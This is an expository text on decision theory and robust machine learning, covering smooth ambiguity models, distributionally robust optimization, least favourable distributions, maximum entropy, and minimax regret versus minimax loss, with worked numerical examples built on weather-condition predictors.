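Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, challenged the claim that the model separates belief from attitude. In his thought experiment, an urn holds one red ball and two others that are each blue or green. The colours of those two depend on a draw from a second urn, which holds one ball labelled r and two labelled b or g in unknown proportions. Drawing r makes one blue and the other green, b makes both blue, and g makes both green.

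People who avoid ambiguity should prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and a bet on "blue or green" to a bet on "red or green". Epstein expects the same pattern for bets on the labels. But a bet on a label is a bet on which colour distribution is correct, and the model assumes expected utility for such bets, which excludes this pattern. He adds that this asymmetry goes in the wrong direction, because less is known about the labels than about the colours. The chance of blue is at least 1/9, since label r has a chance of 1/3 and then gives blue a chance of 1/3, while nothing is known about the chance of label b.

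His second step concerns φ. Suppose the second urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r, and the person learns that at least 20 are labelled b and at least 20 labelled g. A bet on blue should now be worth more. But by symmetry the person gives the three labels equal probability before and after the news. The belief μ has not changed, so the model can explain the higher value only through a change in φ. If φ changes with the situation, economists cannot measure it in a laboratory and then apply it to financial markets, as some had done.

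Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, answered that Epstein's states leave out information the person has. They take a state to be a pair of draws, one from each urn, so that the unknown distribution depends on the composition of the second urn. If that urn has six balls, two labelled r and the others b or g, there are five possible compositions, from four balls labelled b to none. Learning that there is at least one b and one g excludes the two extremes, which changes the belief but not φ.

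This works, for example, if the person considers the compositions equally likely, has utility linear in money, and has an exponential φ with β = $20.

| $100 bet on | All five compositions possible | Extremes excluded |
|---|---|---|
| red, or label r | $33.3 | $33.3 |
| blue | $27.5 | $31.3 |
| label b | $21.1 | $28.9 |

The values satisfy all the rankings that Epstein considered intuitive, including the stronger aversion to bets on the label.

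Epstein had anticipated the use of a larger state space and objected that it makes the model's assumption about bets on distributions impossible to refute, especially when the second urn exists only in the person's mind. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that the assumption is testable when both urns are physical, and that the information given to the person should determine the states before anyone observes the choices. Their reply is convincing for the urns, where the instructions list the information, but a developer has no such list. For weather, the belief could be about t directly, or t could itself depend on an unknown climate, and the measured φ may differ between the two descriptions.

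Epstein also pointed out that preferences over ordinary acts do not determine μ and φ uniquely, so the model relies on bets on distributions, which people rarely make. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave axioms that use only ordinary acts, for the case in which the person believes data can reveal the true distribution. If weather cases continued indefinitely, for example, the long-run share of condition 3 would reveal t, so a bet on t would become an ordinary bet on the sequence.

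Maxmin and the smooth model imply different behaviour in a second thought experiment. Two urns each hold 50 balls, red and blue in unknown proportions, and unconnected people filled them. Epstein saw no value in tossing a coin to decide which urn to bet on, since neither urn hedges the other. Suppose each urn is independently 30% or 70% red, with equal probability. A maxmin person values a $100 bet on red from either urn at $30, with or without the coin. Under the smooth model with β = $20, the coin raises the value from $41.3 to $45.2, because both urns are unlikely to be unfavourable at once. Klibanoff and colleagues found this intuitive. Epstein attributed it to a failure to combine probabilities correctly, and regarded whether people behave this way as an open empirical question. In learning, the smooth model would give a developer a reason to split cases between predictors that depend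 on unrelated unknown frequencies, and maxmin would not.

### When the belief concentrates

As data accumulate, the posterior usually concentrates on one distribution, and the smooth criterion then ranks models by their expected loss under it. Bariletto and Ho prove that their criterion converges to φ of the true expected loss when cases are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Their guarantee on the trained model uses a bound with a term for the curvature of φ that does not shrink with more data, so they also let β grow with the sample size. They describe this as vanishing ambiguity aversion. In the theory of Klibanoff and colleagues, φ is a taste and should stay fixed, and the ambiguity disappears because the belief narrows.

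A learner can become nearly certain of a wrong model when the set it considers omits the true one. Suppose the developer considers only t = 0.05 and t = 0.35, but the true frequency is 0.2. After 100 cases, 20 of them of condition 3, the likelihood ratio is about 5,000 to 1 in favour of 0.35. With the ambiguity gone, the developer chooses B for any φ, although A has the lower true expected loss, 2.87 against 3.07. A Dirichlet process with a broad enough centre avoids this error because its belief covers every frequency, but it still assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones.

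Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, treat aversion to ambiguity among models and concern that the models are misspecified as two parts of a person's preferences. Bayesian DRO with a fixed radius still accounts for possible misspecification when the posterior concentrates on one model. If the posterior concentrates on t = 0.2, the smooth criterion selects A. Bayesian DRO with a χ² ball of radius 0.04 gives 3.49 for A and 3.37 for B, so it still selects B.

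A fixed radius has the opposite fault, because it keeps the learner cautious even if the model fits perfectly. The data give some evidence of how well the model fits. With t = 0.35 as the best available model and an observed frequency of 0.2, the average log-likelihood per case is 0.054 below what the observed frequencies would achieve, and more data will not close the gap. For a correct model, the gap shrinks as 1/n. A developer could therefore make the radius depend on the gap, so that caution fades only when the model explains the data.

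## When does a robust learner behave like a Bayesian one?

A developer who trains against a plain ambiguity set has no belief about which distribution in the set is correct. Under fairly general conditions, however, the robust choice is also the best choice for someone who is certain that one particular distribution in the set is correct.

### The game between learner and nature

The statistician Abraham Wald, whose minimax criterion follows from Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, treated a statistical decision as a game against a fictional player called nature. The learner chooses a model θ, nature chooses a distribution Q from the ambiguity set 𝒬, and the learner incurs the expected loss under Q. Kuhn and colleagues call the problem of finding the worst distribution for a given model "nature's subproblem".

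In DRO the learner moves first and nature responds. If nature moved first, the learner could pick the best model for the distribution already on the table, so moving second never hurts the learner:

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]\ \le\ \min_\theta\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]$$

A distribution that attains the maximum on the left is *least favourable*, meaning that the best achievable expected loss is highest under it.

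Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give conditions under which the two sides are equal. With finitely many outcomes and bounded losses, they are equal if 𝒬 is closed and convex and the learner may choose a model at random. This is a version of von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. A robust choice also exists if the loss profiles the learner can reach by randomising form a closed set, as they always do with finitely many models. These results need further conditions if losses are unbounded or there are infinitely many outcomes.

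When both a least favourable distribution Q\* and a robust choice θ\* exist and the two sides are equal, the pair is a *saddle point*. For every Q in 𝒬 and every θ,

$$\mathbb E_{Q}[\ell(\theta^*,Z)]\ \le\ \mathbb E_{Q^*}[\ell(\theta^*,Z)]\ \le\ \mathbb E_{Q^*}[\ell(\theta,Z)]$$

Let v be the number in the middle. Any pair that satisfies these inequalities has the following properties:

1. By the right-hand inequality, θ\* has the lowest expected loss under Q\*. Statisticians say that θ\* is *Bayes* against Q\*.
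2. By the left-hand inequality, the worst-case loss of θ\* is v.
3. Every other θ has an expected loss of at least v under Q\*, so its worst case is at least v. This makes θ\* a robust choice.
4. Under any other Q, θ\* has a loss of at most v, so the best achievable loss is at most v. This makes Q\* least favourable.

### The table with every distribution allowed

Predictors A, B and C have losses (1, 2, 9), (2, 3, 6) and (5, 5, 5) across three conditions. If the ambiguity set contains every distribution over the conditions, C is the robust choice, with a worst-case loss of 5. Randomising cannot improve on it, because any mixture that includes A or B has an expected loss above 5 in condition 3.

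C is also the ordinary optimum for someone who believes that condition 3 is very common. Under the frequencies (q₁, q₂, q₃), B's expected loss is at least 5 when

$$q_2+4q_3\ge 3$$

and A's is then higher still. The inequality holds for any distribution that gives condition 3 a probability of at least 0.75, and for a few with a probability between two-thirds and 0.75. All of these distributions are least favourable, since C guarantees 5 and nothing does better under them.

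None of them is a credible belief. The training frequency of condition 3 is 0.1. If its true frequency were two-thirds, the chance of seeing it at most twice in 20 cases would be about 1 in 4 million. A developer who chooses C acts as if they held an absurd belief, but they need not actually hold it.

A worst-case distribution need not be least favourable. C has the same loss everywhere, so every distribution is a worst case for it, including the training frequencies, under which A would be the best choice. *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) explains that, for Wasserstein balls and similar sets, every least favourable distribution is a worst case for the robust model, but the worst case that a standard solver returns is generally not least favourable. A developer who takes the solver's output to be the belief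 under which the model is optimal will usually be wrong.

The paper compares the two kinds of distribution for a robust classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s. Both move probability from training images to altered images with the same label, but some of the altered images in the least favourable distribution are truly deceptive. The paper suggests this may be because the least favourable distribution has to be hard for every classifier, while the other only has to be hard for the trained classifier.

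In the table, all the least favourable distributions lead to C, but this is not always so. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026), which studies how to assign treatments when the worst case is measured in regret, notes that several least favourable points may lead to different decision rules.

### Maximum entropy as a robust forecast

Suppose the developer wants to forecast the next condition instead of choosing a predictor. A forecast p gives each condition a probability, and its *log loss* is −log p(x) if condition x occurs. If the developer knows the true distribution Q, the best forecast is Q, and its expected loss is the Shannon entropy of Q, a standard measure of uncertainty. The least favourable distribution is therefore the one with the highest entropy, and it is also the robust forecast.

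This gives a reason for the *maximum entropy principle*, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes advocated: use the distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with what you know. Grünwald and Dawid credit Flemming Topsøe with the game-theoretic version for log loss, from 1979. They extend it to other losses by defining the *generalised entropy* of Q as the lowest expected loss achievable under Q.

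For example, number the conditions 1 to 3 by severity, and suppose the developer is sure only that the average severity is 1.5, as in the training data. The possible distributions are

$$(0.5+u,\ 0.5-2u,\ u),\qquad 0\le u\le 0.25$$

1. Consider a forecast of the form p(x) = exp(a + bx). Its log loss in condition x is −a − bx, which is linear in x.
2. Its expected loss is therefore −a − 1.5b under every distribution in the set. Grünwald and Dawid call such a forecast an *equalizer rule*.
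3. Choose a and b so that the probabilities sum to one and the forecast itself has an average severity of 1.5. This gives (0.616, 0.268, 0.116), in which each condition is 0.434 times as likely as the one before.
4. The forecast is now a member of the set, it is the best forecast under itself, and no distribution in the set makes it worse. It is a saddle point.

This forecast has an expected loss of 0.90 for every distribution in the set. Forecasting the training frequencies, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), gives a lower loss for some of them but a worst-case expected loss of 0.96.

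Distributions of the form in step 1 make up an *exponential family*. The same argument works whenever the known facts are averages. For example, if a developer knows only the mean and variance of a quantity, the robust forecast under log loss is the normal distribution with that mean and variance.

### Logistic regression as a robust classifier

*A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) applies this reasoning to predicting a label Y from inputs X. ERM usually restricts the developer to a small class of models and uses one distribution. Farnia and Tse allow every possible prediction rule but take the worst case over many distributions. Each distribution in their basic set has the same inputs as the training data and the same average of Y times each input, but the label may otherwise depend on the inputs in any way.

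For a label of 0 or 1 and log loss, the robust rule is ordinary logistic regression. A logistic model with coefficients β has the loss

$$\log\big(1+e^{\beta^\top x}\big)-y\,\beta^\top x$$

The expectation of the first term depends only on the distribution of the inputs, and the expectation of the second depends only on the fixed averages. Every logistic model therefore has the same expected loss under all the distributions in the set. The maximum likelihood coefficients are the ones for which the model reproduces the fixed averages, so the fitted model, combined with the training inputs, is itself in the set. As with the weather forecast, the result is a saddle point. (If a line separates the two labels perfectly, there are no finite maximum likelihood coefficients and the argument needs a limit.)

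A developer who fits logistic regression in the usual way therefore gets the best worst-case rule, even among nonlinear rules. The guarantee does not cover a change in the inputs, such as more images taken in fog, because every distribution in the set has the same inputs as the training data.

With squared error, a similar set that also fixes the average of Y² leads to least-squares linear regression. Farnia and Tse also let the averages differ from the training data by up to a margin ε. This adds a penalty of ε times the size of the coefficients, which gives the lasso or a form of ridge regression, depending on how they measure the difference. Bariletto and Ho derived similar penalties from a prior guess, so we can't tell from a penalty alone whether a developer is cautious or has a prior belief.

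### When the learner must choose a single model

Equality in the minimax theorem depends on randomising. Grünwald and Dawid illustrate this with a guess between two outcomes under zero-one loss, when every distribution is possible. The least favourable distribution gives both outcomes the same probability, so every guess is wrong half the time, and always guessing the first outcome is Bayes against it. But this guess is always wrong if the second outcome is certain. Only a fair coin toss keeps the worst-case error rate at one half.

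A robust choice at a saddle point is always Bayes against the least favourable distribution, but a choice that is Bayes against it may not be robust. This problem does not arise when each distribution has only one best choice, as with log loss, but it matters for classification, where ties are common at the least favourable distribution.

Farnia and Tse's classifier for zero-one loss, the *maximum entropy machine*, therefore randomises. It computes a score αᵀx and predicts the positive label with probability (1 + αᵀx)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. Finding the linear rule with the fewest training errors is computationally intractable in general, whereas the robust problem is convex. The method had the lowest or joint-lowest error rate on four of six classification datasets, and a lower error rate than a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, on five. The test cases came from the same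 datasets as the training cases, so these results are evidence of ordinary accuracy, not of robustness to a changed distribution.

A developer often has to deploy one fixed model. In this example, that model is the earlier predictor D, with losses (4, 4, 0), and the frequency t of condition 3 ranges from 0.05 to 0.3.

| Order of play | Outcome | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nature first | t = 0.229, where A and D tie | 3.09 |
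| Learner first, with randomising | A for 34% of cases, D for 66% | 3.09 |
| Learner first, one predictor only | B | 3.43 |

Without randomising, the robust choice is B. But B is not the best choice for any t in the range, because A is better below 0.25 and D is better above 0.217. Sending two-thirds of cases to A and the rest to D gives losses of (2, 2.67, 6), compared with (2, 3, 6) for B, so it does better in condition 2 and equally well in the others. A Bayesian who gave condition 2 any positive probability would therefore never choose B. The choice among five projects in the paper by Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann has the same kind of gap between the robust and Bayesian choices.

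Before D was available, there was no gap, because B was also the best predictor at its own worst frequency, t = 0.3. The developer therefore behaved like someone certain of that frequency. Adding D creates a gap because the set of available profiles is not convex. A robust learner still behaves like a Bayesian one if a single averaged model can perform as well as a random mixture of models. Neural networks of a fixed size generally cannot be averaged in this way, so there may be no distribution under which a robustly trained network is the best network of its size.

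Kuhn and colleagues leave randomising out of their survey because they consider it a more advanced topic. For sequential decision problems, *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control* (2024) treats robust control as a dynamic game between the controller and nature, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an optimal policy that does not randomise.

The ambiguity set must also be convex. If the developer considers only t = 0.05 and t = 0.3, the worst-case losses are the same as for the whole range, but the least favourable frequency, 0.229, is not one of the two scenarios. The learner then behaves like someone who believes in a mixture of the two.

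### A different belief for each problem

A Bayesian uses one belief for every decision, whereas a robust learner's implied belief depends on the loss. For example, when average severity must be 1.5, three common ways of scoring a forecast give different least favourable distributions. The *Brier score* adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, which is coded as 1 for the condition that occurs and 0 for the others.

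| Loss | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
| Brier score | 0.583 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The developer has the same information in each row, so a Bayesian developer could change the forecast when the scoring rule changed, but not the probability assigned to condition 3.

The implied belief also depends on the options. When every distribution over the conditions is possible and the options are A, B and C, the least favourable distributions give condition 3 a probability of at least two-thirds. Once D is available and the learner may randomise, the only least favourable distribution is (0, 0.82, 0.18). Adding D cuts the implied probability of condition 3 to less than a third of its former value, though the developer has learned nothing about the weather. The new distribution also gives zero probability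 to condition 1, which makes up 60% of the training data.

New information causes a similar problem. Grünwald and Dawid acknowledge that maximum entropy is incompatible with Bayesian updating, and their generalisation has the same conflict. Suppose the developer forecasts (0.616, 0.268, 0.116) and then learns that the next case is not condition 3. A Bayesian would raise the probability of condition 1 to 0.697. If the developer instead updates every distribution in the set, the probability of condition 1 can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and the new robust forecast under log loss is 0.5. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should use maximum entropy or worst-case rules.

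The robust learner is therefore Bayesian in each problem separately, but no single belief covers all the problems. This weakens any defence of worst-case training that relies on its being equivalent to Bayesian learning.

### Fear of misspecification in large samples

With a KL penalty, a robust estimator can also be Bayesian under a much less peculiar belief. Andrews and colleagues consider a researcher who estimates an unknown parameter, fears that the model is wrong, and takes the worst case over both the parameter and the data distribution, with the penalty applied to the distribution. In large samples, many estimation problems become equivalent to estimating the mean of a normal distribution from a single draw, X. Classical theory uses this simpler problem to show that no estimator has a lower worst-case loss than the maximum likelihood estimator, which corresponds to X.

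Andrews and colleagues extend the theory to the KL penalty. The optimal estimator in the simpler problem is Bayes under a flat prior, which favours no value of the mean. With squared error and no constraints, that estimator is X, which is why maximum likelihood remains the best choice whatever the value of λ. Only the guaranteed loss changes. If X has variance σ² and λ is the penalty weight, the penalised worst-case loss is

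$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\log\Big(1-\frac{2\sigma^2}{\lambda}\Big)$$

For σ² = 1 and λ = 10, this is 1.12, compared with 1 for a researcher who trusts the model. If λ is at most 2σ², the loss is infinite for every estimator, so the criterion cannot rank them.

Trusting part of the model can change the estimate. In the experiment run by two teams, suppose the researcher assumes that errors in the model don't affect the expected values of the first team's averages. If the researcher assumes nothing more about the errors, maximum likelihood remains optimal. If the researcher also assumes that the errors don't affect the variances, the best estimator adds a linear correction based on the first team's data.

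Andrews and colleagues describe independent work by Adusumilli, also from 2026, that reaches the same conclusion for unconstrained misspecification. Rules that are asymptotically optimal under the model remain so when the decision maker fears the model is wrong. Adusumilli's results cover a broad class of symmetric losses and treatment assignment problems.

Both results are narrower than the claim that maximum likelihood is robust. Andrews and colleagues hold λ fixed as the sample grows and penalize the divergence of the whole sample, which for independent cases is n times the divergence per case. A total divergence of 0.5 allows the frequency of condition 3 to rise from 0.1 to about 0.17 with 20 cases, but only to about 0.107 with 2,000. The researcher therefore guards against errors that shrink as data accumulate. A developer who expects a lasting change, such as a move to a foggier region,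 would have to lower λ in proportion to 1/n to keep guarding against a change of the same size.

The theory also assumes that the parameter has a true value even when the model is wrong, which holds for the average effect of a treatment but generally not for the weights of a neural network.

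## Should the worst case be measured in loss or in regret?

A worst-case objective can use regret instead of loss. A model's regret in a state is its loss minus the lowest loss any available model has in that state. *Minimax regret* selects the model with the smallest maximum regret. Jürg Niehans and Leonard Savage proposed the rule independently around 1950, Savage in a 1951 article on Wald's theory.

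### Two worst cases for one table

The lowest losses in the three weather conditions are 1, 2 and 5. Predictor A achieves the first two and C the third.

| Predictor | Losses | Regrets | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 9 | 0, 0, 4 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 2, 3, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 3, 0 | 5 | 4 |

If every distribution over the conditions is possible, C minimizes worst-case loss and B minimizes worst-case regret. C's loss is 1 lower than B's in condition 3, but 3 higher in condition 1 and 2 higher in condition 2.

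For learning, the developer takes the worst case over an ambiguity set:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]-\min_{\theta'}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta',Z)]\Big\}$$

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) calls this minimax regret optimisation (MRO). MRO treats each distribution as a state and compares the model with the best single model for that distribution. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) follows the usual definition in economics, which calculates regret in each state and then averages it under each distribution.

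These are the distribution dictionary and the data-point dictionary again. Choosing between them made no difference to a worst-case loss, but it can change the regret solution. Suppose again that the frequency t of condition 3 ranges from 0.05 to 0.3.

| Predictor | Highest expected loss | Highest regret per distribution (MRO) | Highest expected regret per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.63 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
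| B | 3.43 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| C | 5.00 | 3.28 | 3.48 |

MRO selects A, and the other two criteria select B. In the per-state version, A has a regret of 4 in condition 3 because C does better there, although C is not the best predictor at any t in the range. The two versions of regret give the same result when every distribution is possible, because a model's regret is highest when one condition is certain.

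### Noise that no model can remove

Suppose a contractor mislabelled some images from condition 1, and the errors add 10 to every predictor's loss there. The worst-case losses become 11 for A, 12 for B and 15 for C, so a developer who minimises worst-case loss switches from C to A. The errors make condition 1 the worst case, but the gaps between the predictors are the same as before, so regret does not change.

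Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which the noise is harmful. The task is to estimate a mean under squared error, and the only estimates available are 0.3 and 0.6. Under the first distribution, every observation is 0.1. Under the second, each observation is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Estimate | Loss, first distribution | Loss, second distribution | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
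| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Any estimate has a loss of at least 0.25 under the second distribution, because the distribution's variance is 0.25. DRO selects 0.6, which gains 0.03 under the noisy distribution and loses 0.21 under the other.

Unavoidable loss can still matter. A pedestrian in fog is exposed to all of the car camera's error, including the part no developer could have prevented. Worst-case loss is the better criterion when loss has to stay below some limit, as a bank's losses must stay below its capital. Regret is better when differences in loss between distributions mostly reflect how noisy the data are.

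### An unchosen predictor can change the choice

Suppose we add a predictor E with losses (20, 20, 0), which is perfect in condition 3 and useless in the other two. The lowest losses in the three conditions become 1, 2 and 0.

| Predictor | Regrets without E | Highest | Regrets with E | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 0, 0, 9 | 9 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 6 | 6 |
| C | 4, 3, 0 | 4 | 4, 3, 5 | 5 |
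| E | – | – | 19, 18, 0 | 19 |

E has the highest regret, so a developer who deploys one predictor would never choose it. But adding E changes the choice from B to C. Decision theorists call this *menu dependence*, where the menu is the set of available acts. Under worst-case loss, adding E cannot change how A, B and C compare.

Agarwal and Zhang's own counterexample to MRO is also a case of menu dependence. Three models have losses of 0, 0.5 and 0.51 under one distribution and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 under another. Their highest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so MRO selects the second model. DRO selects the third, which is only 0.01 worse than the second under the first distribution and 0.5 better under the other. Agarwal and Zhang say the third is arguably the right choice, and suggest that such cases can arise when a model achieves its low loss by overfitting. If the developer removes the first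 model, the highest regrets of the remaining two are 0.5 and 0.01, and MRO also selects the third.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option with the lowest cost in some scenario becomes the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable new option. In the weather table, adding a predictor with losses (−5, 20, 20) would make A the choice, with a highest regret of 6 against 7 for B and 10 for C. Most training losses cannot be negative, which limits the effect. No added predictor with losses of zero or more could make A beat B.

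*Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret is also incompatible with the *decoy effect*, in which people favour an option more once they see another that is clearly inferior to it. Regret depends on the menu only through the best outcome in each state, so adding to any menu an act that is never strictly the best in any state does not change the regrets of the other acts.

### Which axiom each criterion gives up

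Minimax regret's ranking of acts depends on the menu, so no single preference order over acts can represent it. Its axioms concern a family of rankings, one for each menu, or a rule that picks the best acts from each menu. Halpern and Leung compare Stoye's axioms for the per-state version of minimax expected regret with Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maxmin expected utility. Both criteria satisfy transitivity, monotonicity, continuity and uncertainty aversion within a menu, but they differ on other axioms.

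| Condition | Maxmin expected utility | Minimax expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an act never changes how two others compare | Yes | Only if the new act is never strictly best in any state |
| Mixing every act in the menu with the same act h never changes the ranking | Only if h is constant | Yes, for any h |

Maxmin gives up full independence, and minimax regret gives up menu independence. Expected utility satisfies both.

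The independence that regret keeps also protects it from noise. Mixing an act h into every act adds the same amount to every loss in a given state, including the lowest, so the amount cancels when the lowest loss is subtracted to get regret. The contractor's label errors have the same effect. Certainty independence covers only an amount that is the same in every state, so maxmin can respond to noise in condition 1 alone.

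The two criteria also treat constant acts differently. Gilboa and Schmeidler assumed that a constant act cannot hedge anything. Under minimax regret, C can hedge A because C's loss is constant but its regret is not. A and C both have a highest regret of 4, but if a coin toss decides which of them handles each case, the regrets are 2, 1.5 and 2. Stoye's remaining axiom rules out this kind of hedge when every state offers the same set of outcomes. The best outcome is then the same in every state, so minimax regret ranks acts exactly as maxmin does.

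With a single prior, a model's expected regret is its expected loss minus an amount that is the same for every model. Expected regret therefore ranks models as expected utility does, whatever the menu of available models. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses this to identify ambiguity from behaviour, since a regret minimiser whose ranking changes with the menu must perceive ambiguity. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player thinks the probability that her opponent makes a particular move is anywhere from 0.25 to 1. She is indifferent among three of her four actions, but if one of the three is removed, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two.

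### Calibrating the loss of each group

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, study a more general objective for data divided into groups. It subtracts a *calibration constant* r<sub>P</sub> from the expected loss on each group P before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_P\ \big\{\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta,Z)]-r_P\big\}$$

Equal constants give ordinary worst-group training. If each constant is the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves on that group, the result is minimax regret over the groups. If the three conditions are the groups, changing only the constants can produce any of the three choices.

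| Constants | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 6 | 5 | C |
| 1, 2, 5 (best achievable) | 4 | 1 | 4 | B |
| 1, 2, 9 (A's own losses) | 0 | 1 | 4 | A |

The last row illustrates one of their theorems. If a model is a local minimum of the average loss on some mixture of the groups, it is also a local minimum of the calibrated problem whose constants are the model's own group losses. In the other direction, every local minimum of the calibrated problem is a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture, though for neural networks that point may not be a minimum. In practice, choosing the constants amounts to choosing how heavily to weight each group in training.

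The formula has the same form as variational preferences, with r<sub>P</sub> as the penalty on P. In decision theory the penalty represents how implausible a distribution is, but here it represents how much loss the developer is willing to excuse. In minimax regret, r<sub>P</sub> is the lowest achievable expected loss under P, which Grünwald and Dawid call the generalised entropy of P. For a fixed set of models, a developer who uses minimax regret therefore ranks loss profiles like someone with variational preferences, and the difference only appears when the set of models changes.

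Słowik and Bottou describe a group whose images came from bad cameras. Plain DRO optimises for this group alone and allows large losses on other groups in return for small gains on this one. A higher constant prevents this, but it also makes the poor result look acceptable. In the table, using regret makes a loss of 5 in condition 3 look acceptable, though it may be far too high for a car. They therefore recommend that developers first find the best achievable loss on each group and decide whether those losses are acceptable. If not, no robust objective can help, because one model for all the groups cannot do better on a group than the best model for that group alone, and the developer needs better data or a different model.

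### Learning from a finite sample

Agarwal and Zhang analyse how well a developer can minimise regret with n cases from the training distribution. They assume that losses lie between 0 and 1 and do not change too abruptly with the prediction, that no distribution in the set gives any case more than B times its training probability, and that the set is finite. Let r be the lowest worst-case regret any model in the class can achieve. With high probability, and ignoring constants and terms for the size of the model class and of the set, the learned model's regret under every distribution in the set is at most

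$$r+\frac{B}{\sqrt n}$$

With squared error and a convex model class, the bound improves to r + √(rB/n) + B/n. If some model is best under every distribution, r is zero and the error falls as 1/n. For B = 2 and 10,000 cases, the two error terms are 0.02 and 0.0002.

The faster rate comes from comparing models on the same data. For squared error and a convex class, a model's regret is at least the average squared gap between its predictions and the best model's. A model with little regret therefore has nearly the same loss as the best model on most cases, and the difference varies little between samples. The raw loss includes the noise however good the model is. Under the same assumptions, Agarwal and Zhang construct a problem with two distributions in which the DRO solution's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest possible worst-case loss by order √(ln n/n). The two rates apply to errors in different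 quantities, regret and loss, so they do not imply that the MRO solution has the lower worst-case loss.

Agarwal and Zhang also consider distributions that share a best model but differ in noise, such as normal distributions with the same mean and different variances. Under each distribution, the guaranteed loss for MRO is that distribution's own variance plus an estimation error, while for DRO it is the largest variance in the set plus the same error. They support MRO with proofs and constructed examples, which don't show how much it would help on real data.

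### The cost of a baseline

Minimizing worst-case regret takes an extra calculation, because the developer must also find the best model for each distribution. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm first fits one model to each reweighted dataset. It then repeatedly fits a model to a weighted mixture of the distributions and raises the weights of those under which this model has high regret. After T rounds, a random choice among the fitted models comes within an amount of order B/√T of the lowest worst-case regret. Matching the 1/n rate takes n² rounds, or a million fits for 1,000 cases, though n rounds are enough for the 1/√n rate. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of distributions. Agarwal and Zhang leave scalable algorithms for future work, and *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) is about methods that use less computation to minimize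 excess risk, another name for regret.

Worst-case regret has a formula for some infinite sets of distributions. For the set that defines CVaR at tail fraction 1/B, it is the highest CVaR, over all rival models, of the model's loss minus the rival's. Minimising it is harder than minimising CVaR because it also requires a search over rival models. At a tail fraction of 0.2, predictor B has a lower CVaR than predictor A, but both have a worst-case regret of 1.

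The baseline may also be wrong. In the table, suppose the developer estimates the lowest achievable loss in condition 3 as r₃ instead of 5. Minimax regret still selects B if r₃ is between 2 and 8, but it selects C if r₃ is below 2 and A if r₃ is above 8. These estimates are most likely to be poor for small groups, which have few cases for training and testing a dedicated model. Słowik and Bottou suggest adding data from the other groups at a lower weight and tuning that weight on held-out cases from the small group.

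A large neural network may fit every group's training data almost perfectly. Its lowest training loss on each group is then close to zero, so its regret on the training data is almost the same as its loss, and using regret no longer protects against noise. Restoring that protection requires a baseline measured on held-out data.

### What the regret choice implies about beliefs

At a saddle point, a minimax-regret choice is Bayes against a least favourable distribution, just as a robust choice under loss is. The baseline subtracted from the loss to get regret does not depend on the learner's choice of model, so it does not affect which model is best under a given distribution.

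If every distribution is possible and the options are A, B and C, B is the best choice for someone who believes that condition 3 has a frequency between 0.25 and about 0.73, with the other two conditions in the ratio 2 to 1. At a frequency of 0.25, the chance of seeing at most two cases of condition 3 in 20 is about 9%, so the training data do not rule this belief out. Worst-case loss selected C, which only a far less credible belief could justify. But regret's advantage depends on which options are available. If the developer adds E and allows randomising, the only least favourable distribution for regret is (0.25, 0, 0.75).

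A researcher who uses minimax loss or minimax regret chooses a rule in advance that maps each possible data set to an action. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, prove that after the data arrive, the rule's action is still best for someone who updates the least favourable prior by Bayes' rule. But the researcher never held that prior, and may find the updated version unreasonable and want to deviate from the rule. Lim and Park give the example of a regulator that publishes an approval rule for drugs and then rejects a drug that meets it. They propose using the updated prior to check whether the rule is credible, and this check applies equally to loss and regret.

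Updating every prior in the set does not solve the problem. If the set contains every prior over the parameter and the data are possible under every parameter value, the updated set again contains every prior, so the researcher learns nothing. Under Lim and Park's remedy, the researcher needs beliefs about what data are likely to appear, but not about the parameter. After the data arrive, the researcher can use any procedure, such as optimizing for the worst case over a confidence region.

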